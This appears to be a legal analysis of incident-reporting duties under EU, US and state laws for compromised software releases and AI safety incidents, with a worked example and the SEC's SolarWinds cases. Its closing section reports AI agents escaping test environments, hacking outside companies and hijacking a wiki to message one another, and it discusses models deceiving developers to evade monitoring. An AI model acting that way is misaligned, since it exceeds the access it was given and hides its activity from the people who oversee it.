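Most companies that ship an altered component didn't write that component. When a component is vulnerable, the guidance as SCHUTZWERK describes it requires the manufacturer to find out whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether someone is exploiting it there. If the answer to any of these is no, the manufacturer doesn't have to report an exploited vulnerability.

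Asking whether a component is in the product and whether the product uses it works badly when someone has altered the component on purpose. The LiteLLM startup file ran whenever Python started, whether or not the product used LiteLLM. A company that shipped such a file in its product would have introduced malicious code into that product, which is a severe incident under Article 14(5). An altered scanner like Trivy isn't part of the product, but if it ran in the pipeline with access to the publishing credentials, it was capable of leading to an altered release. A manufacturer that checks only whether the bad component is in its product could therefore miss a duty to report.

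Article 13(6) also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The article doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have good reason to report now, since the maintainer may not know about the vulnerability and can warn everyone else who uses the component.

The reporting duty for open-source stewards, in Article 24, also starts later, on 11 December 2027. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must report a severe incident only if it affects systems they provide for developing the software. Individuals who publish free software without making money from it fall outside the Act.

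The steward rules affect many AI packages. Orrick reports that when a company offers paid and free open-source editions of almost the same code, the guidance treats it as a steward for the free one. The company might therefore have no duty to report an altered free edition until December 2027. But the same pipeline often builds both editions, and an intruder who altered the free one could probably have altered the paid one. The company would then have to report because of the paid product.

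Free open-source software can still count as commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. An AI developer's free client library seems to fit this description, since it exists largely so that customers can use the developer's paid model, although no court has yet decided the point. A developer in this position would do better to report a compromise than to argue during an incident that the library isn't commercial.

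The Act's fines may not apply yet. Article 71 brought forward only Article 14 and one chapter, which doesn't contain the rules on fines. On a plain reading, authorities can't fine a company under the Act for a late report until 11 December 2027, though national law may give them other powers. Even after that date, small companies won't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and stewards won't face fines under the Act at all. On the same reading, Article 17's assurance that filing a report doesn't by itself increase a company's liability also doesn't apply until December 2027. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its early reports short.

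### NIS2 and the GDPR

Two other EU laws can apply to the same intrusion. They have different triggers, and their reports may go to different offices.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security, or an exploited vulnerability in it | A national CSIRT and ENISA |
| NIS2 | A significant incident affecting the services of an organisation the directive covers | The national CSIRT or another authority the country has chosen |
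| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The directive covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, so an AI developer that only hosts its model may have to report under NIS2 and not under the Cyber Resilience Act. A developer with both an app and a hosted service may have to report under both laws.

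The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may not apply until the attacker uses a stolen key to open a database of customer records. Whoever is responsible for the records must then report the breach to the regulator. This is often the developer's customer, in which case the developer may only have to tell that customer without undue delay.

### The United States

The US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), doesn't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), the rule was still pending on 11 November, and its final terms and start date were unknown.

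Under CIRCIA, covered organisations would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 proposal would require a report when someone gains unauthorised access to a covered organisation's systems through a compromise of its supply chain. If an altered release gave an attacker access to a covered water company's systems, the company would have to report it even if its water service was not interrupted.

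CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA would require mainly victims to report incidents, while the EU Act requires reports from the company that made the product. US authorities would therefore learn who was harmed, and European authorities would learn which product caused the harm. A developer could also be a covered organisation under CIRCIA, depending on how widely the final rule applies. Commenters urged CISA to narrow the rule's scope.

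Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, notes that only federal civilian agencies have to report to it for now. A standard clause in defence contracts still requires contractors to report to the defence department, within 72 hours of discovery, any incident that affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. A developer that never held such information would normally owe no report under the clause. A listed company may also have to make a stock exchange filing, which has its own test and deadline.

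### One incident on the clock

Suppose Larkfield, the invented transcription company, also sells a paid desktop app across the EU. It has 120 staff, runs a hosted version of its service and holds a US defence contract. At 12:06 UTC on Wednesday 21 October 2026, its staff become reasonably certain that the latest version of the app contains malicious code. Machluf reported the altered LiteLLM release at the same time of day, but the example doesn't describe the obligations of LiteLLM or any other real company.

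| Latest time (UTC) | Recipient | What is due | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Users | What happened and what to do | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 22 October, 12:06 | National CSIRT and ENISA | Early warning | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 22 October, 12:06 | NIS2 authority | Early warning | If the incident is significant for Larkfield's services |
| 24 October, 12:06 | National CSIRT and ENISA | Incident notification | Cyber Resilience Act |
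| 24 October, 12:06 | NIS2 authority | Incident notification | If the incident is significant |
| 24 October, 12:06 | Data protection authority | Breach notification | If staff also knew at 12:06 of a reportable breach of data that Larkfield controls |
| 24 October, 12:06 | US defence department | Incident report | If the incident affected protected defence information or systems |
| 24 November | National CSIRT and ENISA, and the NIS2 authority | Final reports | If Larkfield sent the notifications on 24 October |
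| No deadline | CISA | Voluntary report | CIRCIA rule not yet in force |

The 72-hour deadline falls on a Saturday, and periods counted in hours include weekends. If the CIRCIA rule had been in force and had covered Larkfield, its report to CISA would have been due at the same time, assuming 12:06 was also when staff reasonably believed a reportable incident had occurred.

Filing early brings some later deadlines forward. If Larkfield sends its incident notification on 22 October, the final report is due on 22 November. The platform can also show the wrong deadline. In October, ENISA explained that its 72-hour counter ran for 48 hours from the early warning, and that it planned to correct this in a later release. If Larkfield sent the warning at 18:00 on 21 October, the counter would show a deadline of 18:00 on 23 October, which is 18 hours and 6 minutes too soon. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber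 Resilience Act* gives the second deadline as both 48 hours after the early warning and 72 hours after awareness. The Act counts from awareness, so the 48-hour figure is right only if the manufacturer files the warning exactly at its 24-hour deadline.

The time limit for reporting to data protection authorities may start later than the others. Suppose Larkfield's staff find at 09:00 on 26 October that the attacker used a stolen key to open a hospital's recordings. Larkfield only stores these for the hospital, so it has to tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital would then normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell its data protection authority. If Larkfield were responsible for the recordings itself, it would have until 09:00 on 29 October to tell the authority.

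### Too many forms

In the worst case, Larkfield would send eight reports in about five weeks, not counting its notices to users or a voluntary report to CISA. Three fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, three under NIS2, one under the GDPR and one under the defence contract. Up to six are due in the first three days, and the staff who can answer the questions are the same ones tracing the intruder.

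The EU has partly answered this objection. A manufacturer files once for the whole Union instead of separately in each country, and the early warning needs very little information. The Act also encourages countries to set up a single entry point for reports under several laws. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission (2025) named simpler reporting of security incidents as one of three main areas for reform, but the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, was still revising a compromise text in mid-2026. Many commenters on CISA's rule also wanted it to match other federal rules more closely.

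The complaint is fair, but it is mostly a reason to merge the forms. Nearly all of the reports need the same facts, including when staff learned of the compromise, which versions it affected, what the malicious code could do and what users should do. A developer can keep these facts in one dated record and copy from it. Working out which laws apply is hard in the first hour, so the developer should do that in advance for each product.

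### Reports before the facts are clear

A report written after 24 hours will often be wrong about the cause, as LiteLLM's first explanation was in October 2026. Critics worry that authorities will collect many guesses and that companies will file weak reports just to protect themselves.

The Act's staged deadlines largely solve the problem of having to report before the cause is known. The early warning doesn't require a cause, and NCSC Ireland tells manufacturers not to delay it for deep technical analysis. LiteLLM could have reported the bad version, the suspected attack and the affected channels on the first afternoon, without any of its later corrections. It published the root cause about 57 hours after the upload, which would have been in time even for a 72-hour notification, although the Act doesn't require a root cause until the final report.

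Companies may still file weak reports in borderline cases, especially because the wording covers near misses. A manufacturer can't withdraw a mistaken report itself and has to ask the CSIRT to close it. Still, a CSIRT can tell an unnecessary report from a serious one fairly quickly, whereas it has nothing to work with if no report is filed. The requirement of reasonable certainty should also prevent most false alarms, provided companies don't use it to justify investigating for days before they report.

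### A store of secrets

The platform is a valuable target because it collects details from manufacturers across the EU about vulnerabilities that attackers are using, some of which have no fix. ENISA tested the platform's security before the launch and requires two-factor login. ENISA must also tell the CSIRTs and the Commission about any security incident that affects the platform. Under the October 2025 draft, a CSIRT could also stop sharing reports through the platform after a break-in, which would limit further damage but wouldn't recover anything already stolen.

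Reporting an altered release is less dangerous than reporting an unfixed flaw, because the attacker already knows most of what the report contains. The attacker may not know how much the investigators have found, such as which stolen account they are watching, but the report can usually leave that out at first. The report should never contain working passwords or keys, and the manufacturer can mark how sensitive it considers the rest.

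If the reporting platform is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait and file when it returns, though they may contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime. If customers are still installing an altered release, the developer should phone or email the CSIRT at once. In the US, a programme for critical infrastructure information can shield voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure.

### What authorities can do with the reports

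The best argument for reporting is that an agency can see connections between incidents that a single victim can't. On 9 November 2026 CISA released a more detailed incident form, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to describe what the victim observed. CISA hopes comparable answers will show when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign.

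This would have been useful in March 2026, when the same attackers moved from Trivy to KICS to LiteLLM in five days. But many groups steal credentials from build systems, so a shared technique is weak evidence that two attacks are related. The encryption key and web address reused in the March attacks were much better evidence. Including the malicious file, its digest and the addresses it contacted in a report is likely to help an analyst more than choosing categories carefully.

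Companies also don't have to use the form. As long as reporting is voluntary, CISA will mostly hear from those that already want to cooperate. CISA didn't mention CIRCIA in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the same form will be used for compulsory reports.

The EU now requires reports, but mainly from manufacturers. In mid-October, ENISA still listed voluntary reporting as a later phase of its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which received an upgrade on 4 November. A company that only ran an altered release, or a researcher who discovered one, should therefore contact the national CSIRT directly. The CSIRT may learn from such a report that the manufacturer doesn't know its release was altered.

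## Telling investors, and penalties for misleading statements

Reports to a CSIRT or CISA are mostly not made public. A company whose shares trade on a US exchange may also have to tell its investors in a public report, which customers and the intruder can read. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the current rule in July 2023. The rule is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports.

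### Four business days from a decision

A company must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact or reasonably likely impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it must say so and amend the filing later.

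The SEC's definition of an incident covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. An altered component could therefore require a filing from the developer and from any listed customer that installed it, and each company would judge materiality for itself.

Under Supreme Court rulings, a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Lost customers, lawsuits and damage to reputation count as well as direct costs. The theft of a signing key might be material if large customers stop trusting the developer's updates, even if the key costs little to replace.

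The deadline runs from the company's decision that an incident is material, because a company often discovers an intrusion long before it can judge its importance. If Larkfield were listed in New York and its staff confirmed an altered release on Wednesday 21 October 2026, its executives might conclude on Friday that the incident was material. The filing would then be due on Thursday 29 October. If the deadline ran from discovery, the filing would be due on 27 October, even if no one had worked out how much harm the release had done.

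A company could delay disclosure by putting off this decision, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery". One of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay is postponing a board committee's meeting on the incident. Item 1.05 sets only a deadline for telling investors, so a developer can warn its customers days earlier.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing for up to 30 days by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can be extended, but a company can't grant it to itself. In 2024 the Justice Department twice let AT&T wait, and in July the company announced a theft of customers' call records that it had learned of in April. The exception is of little use when a release has been altered, because customers need a public warning anyway.

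Item 1.05 was in force in April 2026, when SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, and other associations were still urging the SEC to rescind it (*Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K*, 2026). It appears to have remained in force since.

### Four customers of SolarWinds

The SEC's best-known cases about misleading statements began before Item 1.05 existed. After the SolarWinds compromise, it asked hundreds of listed companies to voluntarily describe how the attack had affected them (Davis Polk, *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures*). On 22 October 2024 it charged four companies under older rules against misleading investors. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the announcement. The table combines the penalties with the findings in the SEC's orders.

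| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys, an IT services company | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two SolarWinds-related intrusions, in which the attackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya, a communications company | The intruder had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
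| Check Point, a security firm | It faced intrusions and cyber risks, which it described in generic terms | The attackers had entered its own network | $995,000 |
| Mimecast, an email security company | The intruder had taken some source code and accessed some credentials | The code included half or more of three parts of its service, and the encrypted credentials belonged to about 31,000 customers | $990,000 |

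The SEC accused the companies of negligence, not deliberate deceit. Unisys paid the most partly because the SEC also found fault with its disclosure controls, the procedures meant to get facts from its security staff to the people who wrote its filings. Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024) explains that all four companies settled without admitting or denying fault. No judge tested the SEC's reasoning, so the orders are good evidence of what the SEC objected to in 2024 but weaker evidence of what a court would punish.

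### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. In an amended complaint, quoted in NYU's *SolarWinds Corporation*, the SEC accused the company of "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and of misleading investors about them. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* lists six rulings, one for each of the SEC's theories.

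| What the SEC argued | What the judge did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A "Security Statement" on the company's website misled investors | Let the fraud claim proceed | The alleged gap between the statement and the company's real practices was large enough to mislead |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts misled them too | Rejected it | The claims were too general for an investor to rely on |
| The risk warnings in its filings were too generic | Rejected it | They described the dangers specifically enough |
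| Its first filings after the discovery understated the attack | Rejected it | They conveyed how serious the attack was, at an early stage of the investigation |
| It lacked proper internal accounting controls | Rejected it | The law on these controls concerns financial accounting |
| It lacked proper disclosure controls | Rejected it | It had a system for passing incidents upwards, and misjudging two of them didn't prove the system was defective |

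The surviving claim concerned SolarWinds' specific promises on its website that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access. The SEC alleged that staff knew otherwise and that one password was "solarwinds123". The page was written for customers, but the judge treated it as part of the information available to investors. At this stage he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, so he never decided whether the statement was false.

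The accounting theory would have had the widest effect on release pipelines. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* describes the SEC's argument that a company's accounting controls had to protect its source code and networks because these were critical assets. If the judge had agreed, the SEC could have treated weak protection of a build server as a breach of accounting law, even if the company had never misled anyone. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*, the ruling limits that law to accounting controls.

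The case never reached trial. The parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but on 20 November they filed to dismiss the case. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision to dismiss doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties didn't explain what had changed since July. SolarWinds and Brown paid the SEC nothing and gave up any claim to recover their costs.

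Because the dismissal was "with prejudice", the SEC can't sue the defendants again over the same conduct. The dismissal doesn't cancel the 2024 ruling, which other judges may follow but don't have to. It also doesn't give companies permission to publish untrue statements about their security, since the judge had allowed the SEC's claim over such statements to go forward.

### Which phrases understate

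Companies take a risk when they tell investors that an incident "could" happen after it already has. In remarks on the 2024 settlements, reposted by CISO2CISO, Jorge Tenreiro, then acting head of the SEC's crypto and cyber unit, said that securities law prohibits half-truths and that "there is no exception for statements in risk-factor disclosures". He was referring to Unisys and Check Point.

SolarWinds also used "could" in its filing of 14 December 2020, writing that the flaw in its updates could potentially let an attacker compromise customers' servers. The SEC argued that staff already knew of attacks on customers. The judge accepted the wording because SolarWinds had also disclosed the malicious code in the filing, estimated how many customers had installed it and said that its investigation was continuing. This is reassuring for developers who publish early, because a first notice can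 be incomplete if it conveys how bad the problem may be. Unisys's readers, by contrast, had no reason to suspect an intrusion.

Avaya's reference to a "limited number" of emails may have been accurate, but it encouraged readers to assume that the intruder had reached only emails. A company can avoid this by listing each kind of thing the intruder reached, with a count or a statement that it doesn't have one yet. Mimecast's filings named the right categories but not their size. Mimecast also told investors that the stolen code was incomplete and wouldn't be enough to run its service. An attacker can look for weaknesses without a working copy, so the amount of code stolen mattered more.

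By the same standard, Amazon's first bulletin about its Q Developer extension understated the problem by describing an altered release as an "attempted" change. The bulletin probably didn't break securities law, because a faulty coding extension that harmed no customers is unlikely to matter to Amazon's investors. The largest companies can play down quite serious compromises without misleading investors in the legal sense, which limits how much this law can protect customers.

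### Deterring minimisers or punishing victims

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the 2024 settlements. They argued that the agency was judging the companies in hindsight and faulting them for omitting immaterial details. Holland & Knight likened the theory used against Unisys and Check Point to the one that had failed in court against SolarWinds three months earlier. The comparison is only partly fair, because SolarWinds hadn't worked out what had caused its two early incidents when it issued its warnings, while Unisys and Check Point knew that the SolarWinds attackers had probably got into their networks.

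The complaint about punishing victims has more force against the SolarWinds case, because the SEC built much of that case on employees' frank internal descriptions of weak security. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports industry leaders' fear that this would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing problems down. That would be seriously harmful, since a developer can't fix or report problems that nobody has recorded. But the internal documents put SolarWinds at risk mainly because its website contradicted them. Correcting the website would have removed most of that risk while letting employees keep recording problems.

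Trade associations make a different argument against Item 1.05. In a 2025 petition summarised by the securities law blog Free Writings & Perspectives, they told the SEC that the rule leads to premature disclosure and less useful information for investors. There is evidence for this. In January 2024 Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 about a break-in to its corporate email while reporting no material impact on its operations. That May, the SEC official in charge of company filings asked companies to use Item 8.01, the form's section for voluntary announcements, when an incident was immaterial or they hadn't yet decided whether it was material. The AlphV ransomware gang also tried to exploit the rule in November 2023, before it took effect, by reporting one of its own victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to file.

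The associations want companies to rely on Item 8.01 and their regular reports instead. If the rule stays, they propose limiting it to incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption, as bank regulators do. That limit would suit a brief outage but would work badly for release pipelines, because a stolen signing key causes no harm until someone uses it, and by then the warning is late. The materiality test already excludes trivial incidents, so the SEC's 2024 advice seems to be a better remedy for empty filings.

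The penalties may do little to deter companies. Unisys's $4 million was about 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the four companies together paid just under $7 million. In February 2025 the SEC also replaced Tenreiro's old unit with one whose stated priorities include "fraudulent" cybersecurity disclosures by listed companies, which suggests less interest in negligent ones. Private lawsuits are now probably the larger threat to a company that minimises a compromise. SolarWinds's shareholders got $26 million when they settled theirs in 2022.

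### Listed AI developers, and the FTC

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already had to follow Item 1.05, and Anthropic joined them when it became a listed company in November 2026. The malicious Claude Code extensions of 29 October appeared before the listing. A similar incident today would need a filing only if it was material to investors. That would depend partly on the company's size, and less on the number of users than on what the attackers could reach with those users' credentials. Stolen model weights would be much easier to call material, because the weights are a large part of what investors are paying for. A developer that announced the loss of "a limited amount of model data" when an intruder had copied a whole model would repeat Mimecast's mistake.

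Under US law, investors can also sue a newly listed company over a material misstatement in its prospectus, the document it used to sell its shares. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. An AI developer preparing to list should therefore check its incident records to make sure its risk warnings don't describe something as possible when it has already happened. Developers without listed shares don't file Form 8-K, but securities fraud law still covers what they tell private investors.

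The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act whether or not a company has shareholders. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and the subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

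The FTC has treated a misleading breach notice as deception. In July 2020 Blackbaud, which makes fundraising software for charities, told customers that an intruder hadn't accessed bank account details or social security numbers. Its staff soon learned that this was wrong, but the company didn't correct the statement until the autumn. The SEC fined Blackbaud $3 million in 2023 for misleading investors, and in 2024 the FTC ordered it to improve its security and delete data it no longer needed. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order.

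The FTC considers a statement material if it is likely to affect what customers do. FTC law therefore fits an AI developer that plays down an altered release better than SEC law does. Wrongly telling users that they needn't replace their passwords could be deceptive even if the incident is far too small to affect the share price.

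## Reporting under AI safety laws

Besides securities and consumer law, some AI developers are subject to newer laws because of the size of the models they train. California has required these developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly for disasters, so they don't cover most compromises of a release pipeline.

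### Who must report in the three states

The state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). New York and Illinois use the same threshold. Only the largest training runs pass it, so the laws probably cover no more than a few dozen companies worldwide. Larkfield would have no obligations under any of them.

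These laws place the duty to report on the company that used the computing power. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model with a small fraction of that power doesn't appear to be covered, and neither does a cloud platform that only hosts another developer's weights. If an intruder altered the platform's copy, the platform would have no duty to report the change, and the original developer might never find out.

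| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
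| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives two starting points for its 72-hour deadline. A cautious developer will count from the earlier one, which is usually when it first reasonably believes an incident has occurred. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, so a developer can use the same text for all of them.

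The laws require all frontier developers to report, but penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. New York's lawmakers amended their act to bring it closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same model. Any of four events qualifies:

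- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. In that incident, the model must help to create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.
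- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first event is the closest to a pipeline compromise, but it is reportable only if it causes injury. Suppose a developer finds on 4 March 2027 that an intruder has altered the weights of a released frontier model so that it occasionally gives wrong drug doses. Nobody knows of any injury, so the developer owes no report in any of the three states. On 20 March a hospital tells the developer that one of those answers injured a patient. The New York and Illinois reports are now due on 23 March, 19 days after the discovery, and the California report is due on 4 April. If the hospital had not connected the injury to the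 model, the developer would still owe no report.

The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury, and altered weights aren't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. On the plain wording, a developer that expected injuries within hours would have no legal duty to call the authorities.

Only the fourth event requires no harm. It could cover some tampering, such as when an intruder trains a model to hide dangerous behaviour from its developer's monitoring. But the developer would have to show that the model itself was deceiving it, which is harder than showing that the weights had changed.

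California's SB 53 also contains a second, wider definition in its whistleblower rules. It covers tampering with weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. This definition only helps decide which employees the whistleblower rules protect and doesn't extend the duty to report. Still, it shows that the legislature had broader wording available and used the narrower wording for reports.

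### The EU's definition and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's reporting duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure, so a model can be covered in the EU but not in California. Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but sets no deadline in days.

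Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act, which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much wider than the American one, because a single person's serious illness or a breach of discrimination law could qualify, but both require harm to have occurred.

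The deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set a different period for each kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
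| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which doesn't require proof. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes that the two-day period applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

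The five-day period matters most for release pipelines. The Code lists the theft of model weights, including cases where the model copies itself out, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. It doesn't list the alteration of weights, but an intruder who can alter weights usually has at least as much access as one who can copy them, so a signatory would struggle to justify reporting only the theft. The AI Act itself contains no five-day period, although the law firm BCLP describes it as a timeline in the Act.

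A theft of weights that has hurt nobody is reportable under the Code but isn't clearly a serious incident under the Act, unless copying something worth billions counts as serious harm to property. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report the theft. Signatories have some room to argue too, since the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

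### Four events under each law

The table applies each definition to four events that could follow a break-in, assuming nobody has yet traced any harm to them.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, on its own wording | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder may have copied a signing certificate | No | No | Probably not, because the model isn't involved |
| An attacker altered a client library | No | Probably not | Unclear, because the breach affects software around the model |
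| Someone changed the system prompt or a safety filter without authority | No | Not until it leads to one of the listed harms | Unclear, and it depends on whether the change counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Someone altered the weights | Not until someone dies or is injured, unless the model also deceives its developer | Probably not until it leads to one of the listed harms | Probably yes, within five days |

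The first two events matter less than they appear to in the table, because the Cyber Resilience Act already requires reports of many such compromises in the EU. An altered client library could cost customers more than $1 billion without becoming a critical safety incident, because the model itself would have played no part in the loss.

The laws cover the third event less well. The first American trigger covers only weights, so if an intruder switched off a safety filter and someone was hurt as a result, the developer would have to report it only if it counted as "loss of control" of the model, a phrase none of the three laws defines. If the developer sells the model only as a hosted service, the Cyber Resilience Act normally doesn't apply either. An unauthorised change like the two at xAI in 2025 could therefore reach every user without any of these laws clearly requiring a report.

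### Agents that left the test environment

The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are the first real test of when the EU reporting duty applies. They concern AI agents that escaped test environments, but a pipeline intrusion also raises the issue of whether a developer must report something that happens before a release.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Commission officials said both developers had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September OpenAI confirmed another case, discovered by outside researchers, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used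 it to pass messages to one another.

OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. The same difficulty arises with altered weights that have hurt nobody. OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

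On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more detailed questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had been filing reports but these didn't give Brussels an overall picture. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings, possibly that month. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

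Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the Hugging Face hack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, disagrees because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

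Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a third position. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since an escaped model does its victims the same harm whether or not it was for sale. It is harder to reconcile with the text of the rules, because a model that hacks a company hasn't obviously been placed on the market. The SME Alliance's argument is stronger for a released model. No court has ruled on either argument.

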